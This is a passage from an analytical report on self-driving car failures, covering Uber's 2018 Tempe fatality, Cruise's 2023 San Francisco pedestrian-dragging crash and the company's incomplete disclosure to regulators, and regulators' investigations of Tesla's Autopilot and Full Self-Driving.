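Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. The car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it.

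An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of Herzberg. She appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before the crash, but the video makes the road look much darker than it was. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the software was driving, but three months later her department called it "entirely avoidable".

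The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, usually by someone who has seen it work well many times. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Researchers have found the same problem in air traffic control and in simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB had already found it on the bridge of a passenger ship that ran aground. People are especially bad at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, so better software can make the person watching it less reliable. If an update halves the number of dangerous errors but makes the safety driver twice as likely to miss each one, the number of crashes stays the same.

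Complacency doesn't fully explain why Vasquez was streaming a television show. A person can lose concentration while looking at the road, but Vasquez broke a rule she knew about. Still, a company that relies on hundreds of people to watch a machine for hours has to expect some of them to break the rules. Uber had already caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the other nine.

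Uber's own camera recorded Vasquez, so the company could have caught her too. Supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

Until autumn 2017, each car carried a driver who watched the road and a second person in the passenger seat who noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person and gave the driver a tablet that made note-taking easier. A company spokesman later said the second person had only handled data and had no safety role. The NTSB, however, found that the second person had provided another pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver to do the job. It also found that the driver now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

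A second person in the car could make a large difference even if that person were no more attentive than Vasquez. If two people each look away 34 per cent of the time, independently, both are looking away only about 12 per cent of the time. The bigger benefit in practice would probably have been deterrence, since few people would stream a television show while sitting next to a colleague. General Motors' Cruise, a rival, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber later admitted that it had underestimated how difficult the safety drivers' task was, Streetsblog reported.

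### Pressure and warnings inside Uber

Uber told the NTSB that moving from two safety drivers to one let it put more test cars on the road. This is the best evidence that the wish to move faster weakened a safeguard, because the company gave the reason itself. A second driver also makes each test mile more expensive, so a company that needs millions of miles has a reason to use only one.

The NTSB also found that the self-driving unit, which employed more than 1,000 people, had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. Uber's policy required safety drivers to take drug tests before hiring, at random and after crashes, but Vasquez never took one, even after Herzberg's death. The board ruled out impairment as a factor and treated the missing tests as a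 sign that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

The New York Times reported within days of the crash that Uber aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018, and that some employees had told managers they feared a lone driver would struggle to stay alert. That goal is consistent with the rush to put more cars on the road, but it doesn't prove that Uber removed the second person to meet it.

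The most detailed warning became public nine months after the crash. Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, had emailed the unit's top executives five days before Herzberg died. The recipients included the head of the unit, Eric Meyhofer, according to Gizmodo. Miller warned that the software was dangerous, that the safety drivers lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. Miller asked Uber to put a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018) and urged the unit to work on "establishing a culture rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018).

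Miller's figures are alarming but hard to compare with the official ones. Test cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles, and safety drivers had to take over every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February". That would be about 14 cases in one month, while the 37 incidents in Uber's records average about two a month. Miller may have been counting minor scrapes and damage that happened while people were driving, which Uber's list of incidents in autonomous mode would leave out.

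The software may have seemed dependable enough to lull Vasquez into complacency, even if safety drivers had to take over every few miles on average. She was on a loop that the fleet had driven tens of thousands of times, and she had not needed to take over for the last 19 minutes.

The email reached executives too late for a long review, but they could have grounded the cars or put the second person back in them within days. Miller was also describing problems that had built up over months. Of the three possibilities set out earlier, Herzberg's death therefore best fits the third, in which a company knows of a weakness and keeps the system running. Uber knew that its software did not expect jaywalkers and that its drivers sometimes used their phones. It seems not to have considered what would happen if a driver was using a phone when a jaywalker crossed.

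### Prosecution, repairs and the sale to Aurora

Uber stopped testing in all its cities the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state, and in May Uber closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez. Arizona had not required an application or a safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing causes that Uber assessed risk poorly, supervised its drivers weakly and did not guard against their complacency, and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine. The board does not assign legal blame. Its vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable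 and avoidable" in an added statement.

Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so they handed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, the county attorney there found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and sent the question of Vasquez's conduct back to Maricopa. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Nobody faced charges for removing the second person or for failing to watch the camera footage.

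Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. It had fixed nearly every weakness that contributed to the crash. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked immediately in an emergency, even if it could only soften the impact. Volvo's braking system, which had been incompatible with Uber's radars, could stay on after Uber changed the radars' frequency. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

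Uber reran the crash in simulation with its software of September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This is weak evidence of general safety, since the engineers knew which case they had to pass. It does suggest that Uber was able to make the repairs, most of which took less than nine months. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the braking delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

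In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, a self-driving company whose founders include Chris Urmson, the former technical head of Google's car project. Uber received a stake of about 26 per cent in Aurora. The crash was at most one cause of the deal, which came almost three years later, while Uber was trying to become profitable. Uber now offers driverless rides through partners such as Avride.

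## Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

When Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, Cruise was still testing with two people in each car. By the summer of 2023, it was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. General Motors (GM) had bought the company in 2016 and owned about 79 per cent of it. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian, and one of Cruise's taxis then ran her over. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

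Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's statements to the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's behaviour. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, after blacking out parts of Exponent's. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined their timelines and judged the car's behaviour more harshly than either firm had.

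### Growth over the city's objections

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. GM told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In its annual report for 2022, GM said it aimed to deliver the service "as soon as possible", with safety as the condition for expanding. Cruise was also exploring Nashville, Phoenix, Austin, Japan and Dubai.

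By 2023, Cruise and Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the city's emergency services had complained dozens of times about cars that blocked roads or got in the way at emergencies. The city could not stop the companies because the state issues the permits. On 10 August, after a contentious hearing, the Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge the general public for driverless rides throughout the city.

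A day later, a line of stalled Cruise cars clogged streets in North Beach. On 17 August, a Cruise taxi drove through a green light and collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, injuring the taxi's passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, then had Cruise halve its fleet. Cruise kept expanding within that limit and planned to launch in Los Angeles and other cities. The DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco.

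Koopman considers the earlier incidents ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too soon. Those incidents showed that Cruise's cars coped badly in unusual situations, and the aftermath of a crash is one, though none of them pointed to the particular failure of 2 October.

### From the crosswalk to the second stop

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light on the edge of Market Street, in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off. On the far side of the intersection, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against the signal, 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

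The pedestrian spent 2.6 seconds crossing the Cruise car's lane. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

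Until then, Cruise's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately. The paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Koopman infers that the software could not represent a crash between two other road users, and so could not predict that the crash might throw one of them into the robotaxi's lane.

The woman tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car. The software had lost track of her within a second of the Nissan hitting her and afterwards recognised her only occasionally. It sent a braking command a quarter of a second before the Cruise car hit her, because it had detected an unidentified object in the road ahead. The car had slowed by half a mile per hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her.

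The software's next action depended on which part of the car had hit her, which it inferred from her tracked position just before the impact. By then she was so close to the front bumper that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Cruise had programmed the car to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise had mislabelled the lane's edge in its map, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop. The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

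The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified them. Her body's resistance ended the manoeuvre by making the wheels turn at different speeds. According to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems wrongly attributed this to a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car slowed and stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her, with a rear wheel on her legs. It might otherwise have driven up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. She survived with severe injuries.

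### How a safety manoeuvre caused harm

Cruise meant the pull-over as a safety measure, because a car at the side of a busy street is less likely to cause another crash or hold up an ambulance than one stopped in traffic. Koopman thinks Cruise may have made its cars pull over at once because the city had criticised them so often for blocking lanes, but the published reports give no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

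The car was already stopped and stable, which is all that such a condition requires, when it began moving to a position that would have been slightly better if nobody had been underneath. The software could not reliably judge whether someone was there, because a collision can damage a car's sensors, and the person it has hit may be lying where the sensors cannot detect them.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough to prevent the dragging. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent concluded that the uncertain labels had not contributed to the car's second movement. Cruise had in effect decided that a car could hit a person with its side and then drive on without anyone checking where that person was. A person hit by the side of a car can easily end up under its wheels, so engineers could have found this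 weakness by reading the design, as they could have with Uber's rule for discarding an object's history.

The simplest alternative is to keep a car that may have hit a person where it is until a human has checked the scene. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already dragging the woman. One operator later described seeing her flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited for the operator's decision, it would have blocked one lane of a 25 mph street for perhaps a minute, and the operator would very probably have kept it still.

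Such a rule would sometimes make cars block traffic after hitting a plastic bin, and on a motorway a stationary car can cause a worse crash than the first. A company could allow for that by making the rule depend on the speed of the road. In its recall filing a month later, Cruise described its own fix, a software update that would have kept the car stationary in these circumstances.

Koopman also criticises the software for no longer accounting for the woman once it lost track of her. A pedestrian who disappears from tracking a few feet from the car is almost certainly still nearby, so the software could have treated her as present until it had evidence that she had left. This would have helped both before and after the impact.

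He also argues that a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging. Uber's crash is a reason to doubt how well safety drivers anticipate crashes, but here the driver would only have had to notice that the car had run somebody over. Even Uber's distracted driver in Tempe braked within a second of the impact.

### Whether the first impact was unavoidable

When Cruise released the reports in January 2024, it said its car "unavoidably struck" the woman. Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Such a driver might not have expected a person to come from that direction, and glare or the windscreen pillar might have hidden her.

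Koopman disputes this using Exponent's own detailed analysis. The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead of it, when the car was doing 18.4 mph. If it had begun braking then, it would have stopped before reaching her.

A car braking at 0.8 g from that speed needs about 14 feet to stop, which leaves 7 feet, or just over a quarter of a second, to react. The Cruise car took about half a second to send its command. Human drivers usually need a second or more, so Exponent is probably right that a person who first reacted when she landed would have hit her. But companies often promote driverless cars for their fast reactions, and a car with a somewhat faster computer could have stopped in time. Even a slightly earlier response would have made the impact less severe.

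A driver who reacted to the first crash would have had much more time. When the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car was, by a rough calculation, 75 feet from where it ran her over. At 17.6 mph, it could have waited more than two seconds before braking hard and still stopped before reaching her. Exponent's summary states that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with these distances. Some human drivers would surely have braked on seeing a car hit someone in the next lane.

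Koopman also objects that the car sped up while the woman was still in front of it, which he thinks may have broken California law. The law is less strict than he suggests. It requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed or take "any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety, and the software correctly predicted that she would clear the lane. Still, slowing down would have helped a great deal as defensive driving. Even if the car had only held its speed at 5.5 mph until she left its lane, it would have reached the crash site almost two seconds later.

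So "unavoidably" is too strong, although a human would have had difficulty avoiding the first impact, and the Nissan's driver bears most of the blame for it. This doesn't excuse the dragging, since Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Cruise's contractors, both remote staff and one at the scene, had the first evidence of the dragging. The contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, including some of a trail of blood on the road. Cruise first classified the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to its most serious category. Emergency services came because a bystander called them, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had done so.

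Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee, as opposed to a contractor, knew that night that the car had dragged the pedestrian. At 3:45 the next morning, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in an internal chat channel with 77 employees that the car had stopped and then driven another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood replied that he believed so. At 6 a.m., staff discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people.

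During that meeting, chief operating officer Gil West told six senior leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, that the car had moved. In the reply that Luu quotes, Vogt suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position. He thought the result might be "quite powerful".

Vogt's reply reflects the concern of Cruise's leaders, since the previous evening, about early news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. The stories did so partly because the fire department's statement didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had good reason to correct them, but it told reporters that its car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. It was still saying this that afternoon, hours after its leaders had learned otherwise. At 6:45 a.m., they had considered amending the company's public statement and decided against it. The dragging became public on 6 October,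 when Forbes reported it based on a local politician's account.

Wood also showed, or tried to show, officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, but his home internet connection kept failing. Cruise had planned to play the video without comment and wait for questions.

| Audience | What Cruise did on 3 October | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Played the video over a poor connection without mentioning the dragging | An adviser noticed the car move again but didn't ask about the dragging |
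| NHTSA | Played a video that froze, without mentioning the dragging | Cruise sent the full video within hours, but first described the dragging in writing in November |
| DMV | Probably played the full video over a poor connection, without mentioning the dragging | The DMV heard of the dragging from another agency and received the video on 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Played the full video several times | The officials saw the dragging and asked about it at once |
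| Public Utilities Commission | Left the dragging out of a phone call | Cruise sent the video on 19 October |
| Reporters | Showed a clip that left out the dragging | Cruise confirmed the dragging on 24 October |

Cruise's staff knew they were leaving out the car's second movement. In the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called it the "biggest issue". The team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked why the car had moved, and afterwards marked it "not discussed". That afternoon, Cruise filed a written crash report with NHTSA that ended with the robotaxi hitting the woman, although the agency's rules call for details of what happens after a crash. A paralegal drafted the report, and Fenrick and the communications director approved it. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates.

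Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to city officials, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

This is fairly convincing about Cruise's plan for the morning, but much less so about its later silence. After the DMV meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in" to the car's second movement. Other employees recalled hearing that attendees felt lucky not to have been asked about it, and nobody contacted the DMV to explain. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Its finding also covers only regulators, not reporters, whom Cruise's leaders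 deliberately chose not to tell.

Cruise also decided that day to keep its fleet on the road, which mattered more for safety. At 12:40 p.m., its engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the cars until they had a fix. Vogt and West refused, citing the cars' overall record, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

The crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That record gave some evidence of how often the cars hit people, but only this one example of what they did after a collision. Cruise knew of a dangerous failure mode from 3 October but kept the cars in service until the fleet stopped more than three weeks later, much as Waymo kept its cars in service after its first flood warning in San Antonio.

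### Suspension, fines and closure

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, covering this crash and three other incidents. On 24 October, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise had learned only the day before, through a political consultant, that the DMV might do this. It then stopped driverless operations in every city, and on 2 November it recalled 950 cars.

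Vogt resigned on 19 November, and the chief product officer, Dan Kan, left too. In December, nine other senior people left and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce. The company resumed testing in 2024 with people behind the wheel but never again carried passengers without a driver.

In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay the Public Utilities Commission a $75,000 penalty, and it eventually paid $112,500. In May, the press reported that the injured woman would receive between $8 million and $12 million. On 30 September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports and accepted closer supervision. On 14 November, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution.

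The last of these weakens Quinn Emanuel's finding. The false report was the one from 3 October, which omitted the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, but that did not excuse leaving the most important fact out of the written report.

On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the work into driver assistance for its own cars. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected the change to save over $1 billion a year. GM said building up the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, and it did not blame the crash.

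### The crash, the concealment and the cost

The DMV said it suspended Cruise because its cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in an incident, and because the company had failed to disclose the pull-over. The safety concern might have justified a suspension even if Cruise had been completely open.

Koopman thinks the DMV arguably suspended Cruise more because it felt duped than because of the crash itself. The timing somewhat supports him, because the DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted. After the fire-engine crash in August, which Cruise did not conceal, the DMV had reduced the fleet but let the service continue. If Cruise had been open about the dragging, the DMV would therefore probably have limited the fleet again or imposed a shorter suspension. Cruise developed a fix within a month, but restoring regulators' trust took far longer and had to be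 done after the company had lost most of its leaders.

The concealment explains the closure of the business less well. GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the crash, which suggests that the scandal alone did not persuade it to quit. Argo AI had shut down in 2022 without any comparable scandal. Waymo, funded by Alphabet, kept expanding after Cruise took its cars off the streets. GM was already losing heavily on Cruise before the crash, including about $1.9 billion in 2022.

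The suspension made those losses harder to bear. Cruise lost GM about $2.7 billion in 2023. At that rate, the fourteen months between the crash and GM's decision would have cost about $3 billion, although GM cut Cruise's spending in 2024. Cruise earned no driverless fares for nearly all of that time, while its main rival gained customers. Cruise might well have closed eventually even with a clean record, but the crash and the company's handling of it took away the time in which it had hoped to prove that robotaxis could be profitable.

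The fines and the reported settlement with the injured woman came to between $10 million and $14 million, less than two days of Cruise's losses in 2023. A company losing money at that rate has little reason to fear such sums. Losing its permit cost Cruise far more. It might have kept the permit, or regained it sooner, if someone had called the DMV on the afternoon of 3 October.

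## Tesla: driver assistance sold to the public, then robotaxis

Uber and Cruise developed their software in their own cars and paid people to supervise it. Tesla sold its software to car owners, who supervise it and supply much of the driving data used to train it. The company planned to remove the human supervisor later. In 2015 it launched Autopilot, which steers within a lane and adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. In 2020 it gave selected owners a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Both systems only assist a human driver, despite their names.

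This route saves Tesla the cost of a large test fleet and gives it far more data than its rivals have. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a post in which Tesla claims that its cars worldwide cover half a million miles every three and a half minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. Waymo's driverless cars had covered roughly that distance in their whole history by 2026. Most of Tesla's miles are ordinary human driving, but they include many rare situations, which a learned system badly needs.

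Miles driven under an owner's supervision are much weaker evidence that the software can drive alone. When an owner takes over, Tesla can only estimate whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Owners also do a safety driver's job without training or a supervisor, and Uber could not keep even its paid safety drivers attentive.

### Cameras alone and a single trained model

Tesla's cars used a forward radar as well as cameras until 2021, when the company began to rely on cameras alone. Elon Musk argues that people drive with their eyes and that a second kind of sensor adds risk, because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict. Cameras are also cheap, which matters because Tesla fits them to every car it sells.

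The argument for radar is that different sensors fail in different conditions. Low sun can blind a camera but does not affect radar. Suppose that in glare the cameras miss a stopped car once in 100 encounters and radar misses it once in 10. If the failures are independent, both miss it only once in 1,000, so adding radar helps even though it is the worse sensor. But radar also picks up bridges and road signs, so a car that braked for every echo would brake unnecessarily.

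That problem continued after Tesla removed radar. Owners of newer Teslas complained that their cars slowed suddenly at high speed with nothing ahead, and NHTSA investigated. It closed the case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" but reserved the right to act later.

In 2024, Tesla moved its customers to an end-to-end version of FSD, which contains little hand-written code. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, has defended this approach with the example of a car that must either drive through a large puddle or move into the oncoming lane. He argues that engineers would struggle to write a rule for this because the choice depends on so many details, but a model can learn it from human drivers.

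The drawback is that no line of code makes the car stop at a red light. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, starting with 58 incidents, according to Electrek (2026). By December the count was 62, and many of the drivers told regulators that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically, Newsday reported. Without knowing how far these cars drove, one can't say whether FSD runs red lights more often than human drivers do. Tesla twice got more time to hand over its crash data.

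### Drivers who stopped watching

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier incidents. In 16 crashes involving emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, NHTSA found that Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average, which is too little time for an inattentive driver to react.

NHTSA then examined 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

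| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Test version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot unrelated or not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Too little evidence to classify | 131 | 4 |
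| Other | 37 | 0 |

Almost 40 per cent of the crashes were another vehicle's fault, had nothing to do with Autopilot or could not be classified. For 109 of the 211 frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten in 19 of those 59. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with suitable data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

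These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among the companies it compared, because Tesla combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with software they could use almost anywhere. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas rival systems paused and resumed. Rivals also used words such as "assist" in their systems' names, while "Autopilot" suggests that nobody needs to drive. NHTSA described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

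The figures include only crashes, so they don't show that Autopilot makes crashes more frequent. NHTSA found a defect because attentive drivers could have avoided so many of the crashes.

Tesla had known about that pattern for years. In 2016, a Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The following year, the NTSB recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to detect an inattentive driver. Another fatal crash occurred in July 2023, when a Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a turning lorry in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

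### A recall that may not have worked

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million American cars with Autopilot. It conceded in the filing that its controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse, but disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The remedy was an over-the-air update meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. By January 2026, 98.8 per cent of the cars had the update, a rate calculated from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

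NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update had solved the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million cars would not prove much, because some would happen under any remedy. The agency's tests are stronger evidence. With the camera covered, it found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported. The inquiry appears to still be open.

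### Tesla's case that its software saves lives

Tesla tells regulators and courts that it has repeatedly warned drivers to stay ready to take over, and that a driver who looks away is therefore misusing the product. It also argues that its software makes driving safer overall. In late 2025, it claimed about five million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers in general.

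This second argument is serious, because a product that a human supervises should be judged by how often the driver and software, working together, crash. Software doesn't drink or fall asleep, and it could catch enough human errors to outweigh the new errors it introduces. NHTSA's 211 crashes are compatible with that, because nobody reports the crashes that Autopilot prevents.

But Tesla's figures are poor evidence for it. Its cars report crashes automatically only if they have a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, and NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the US. Comparing only airbag crashes could still be fair if Tesla counted human drivers' crashes in the same way and learned of every airbag crash involving its own system.

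Drivers also choose when to use the software, which can distort comparisons with ordinary driving. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in towns. Suppose also that ordinary driving is split evenly between the two, while owners do 90 per cent of their Autopilot miles on motorways. Software that made no difference would then seem to cut crashes by 48 per cent. Newer cars and wealthier, older owners can also distort a comparison. A better test would compare the same cars on the same kinds of road with the software on and off, and count a crash against the software if the driver took over just before it. Outsiders would need Tesla's raw data to do that.

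Tesla can repair millions of cars remotely, which is an advantage even if the Autopilot remedy was weak. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone, after Tesla improved its obstacle detection through over-the-air updates. The investigation covered 2.59 million cars and found only minor damage, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

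### Driving into glare, fog and dust

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash in poor visibility. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the victim was a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

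NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect ordinary conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes revealed by Tesla's answers, the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data labeling had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may be more.

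A driver with a clear view of the road may not realise that the car's cameras can't see it. Watching the traffic is then not enough, because the driver also has to guess what the software has missed. An alert is therefore essential, but drivers learn to ignore one that warns them too often. Uber faced the same trade-off with its emergency braking. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why.

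NHTSA upgraded the case on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the case to about 3.2 million cars and adds six recent incidents for review.

In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. In one, it asked for every internal message about "Radar Saves Us", a document that Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title is suggestive, but the text is not public. If engineers used it to warn of glare before Tesla gave up radar, Tesla knew of the failure mode and released the system anyway, but a document written after the crashes would be weak evidence of what Tesla knew at release.

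Another request concerns Tesla's claim, on its April 2025 earnings call, that it had developed a way of counting photons directly that eliminates the effect of glare. Eleven months later, NHTSA still did not know which cars had the updated detection system. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the agency's latest published step, gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us".

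### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do and had let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

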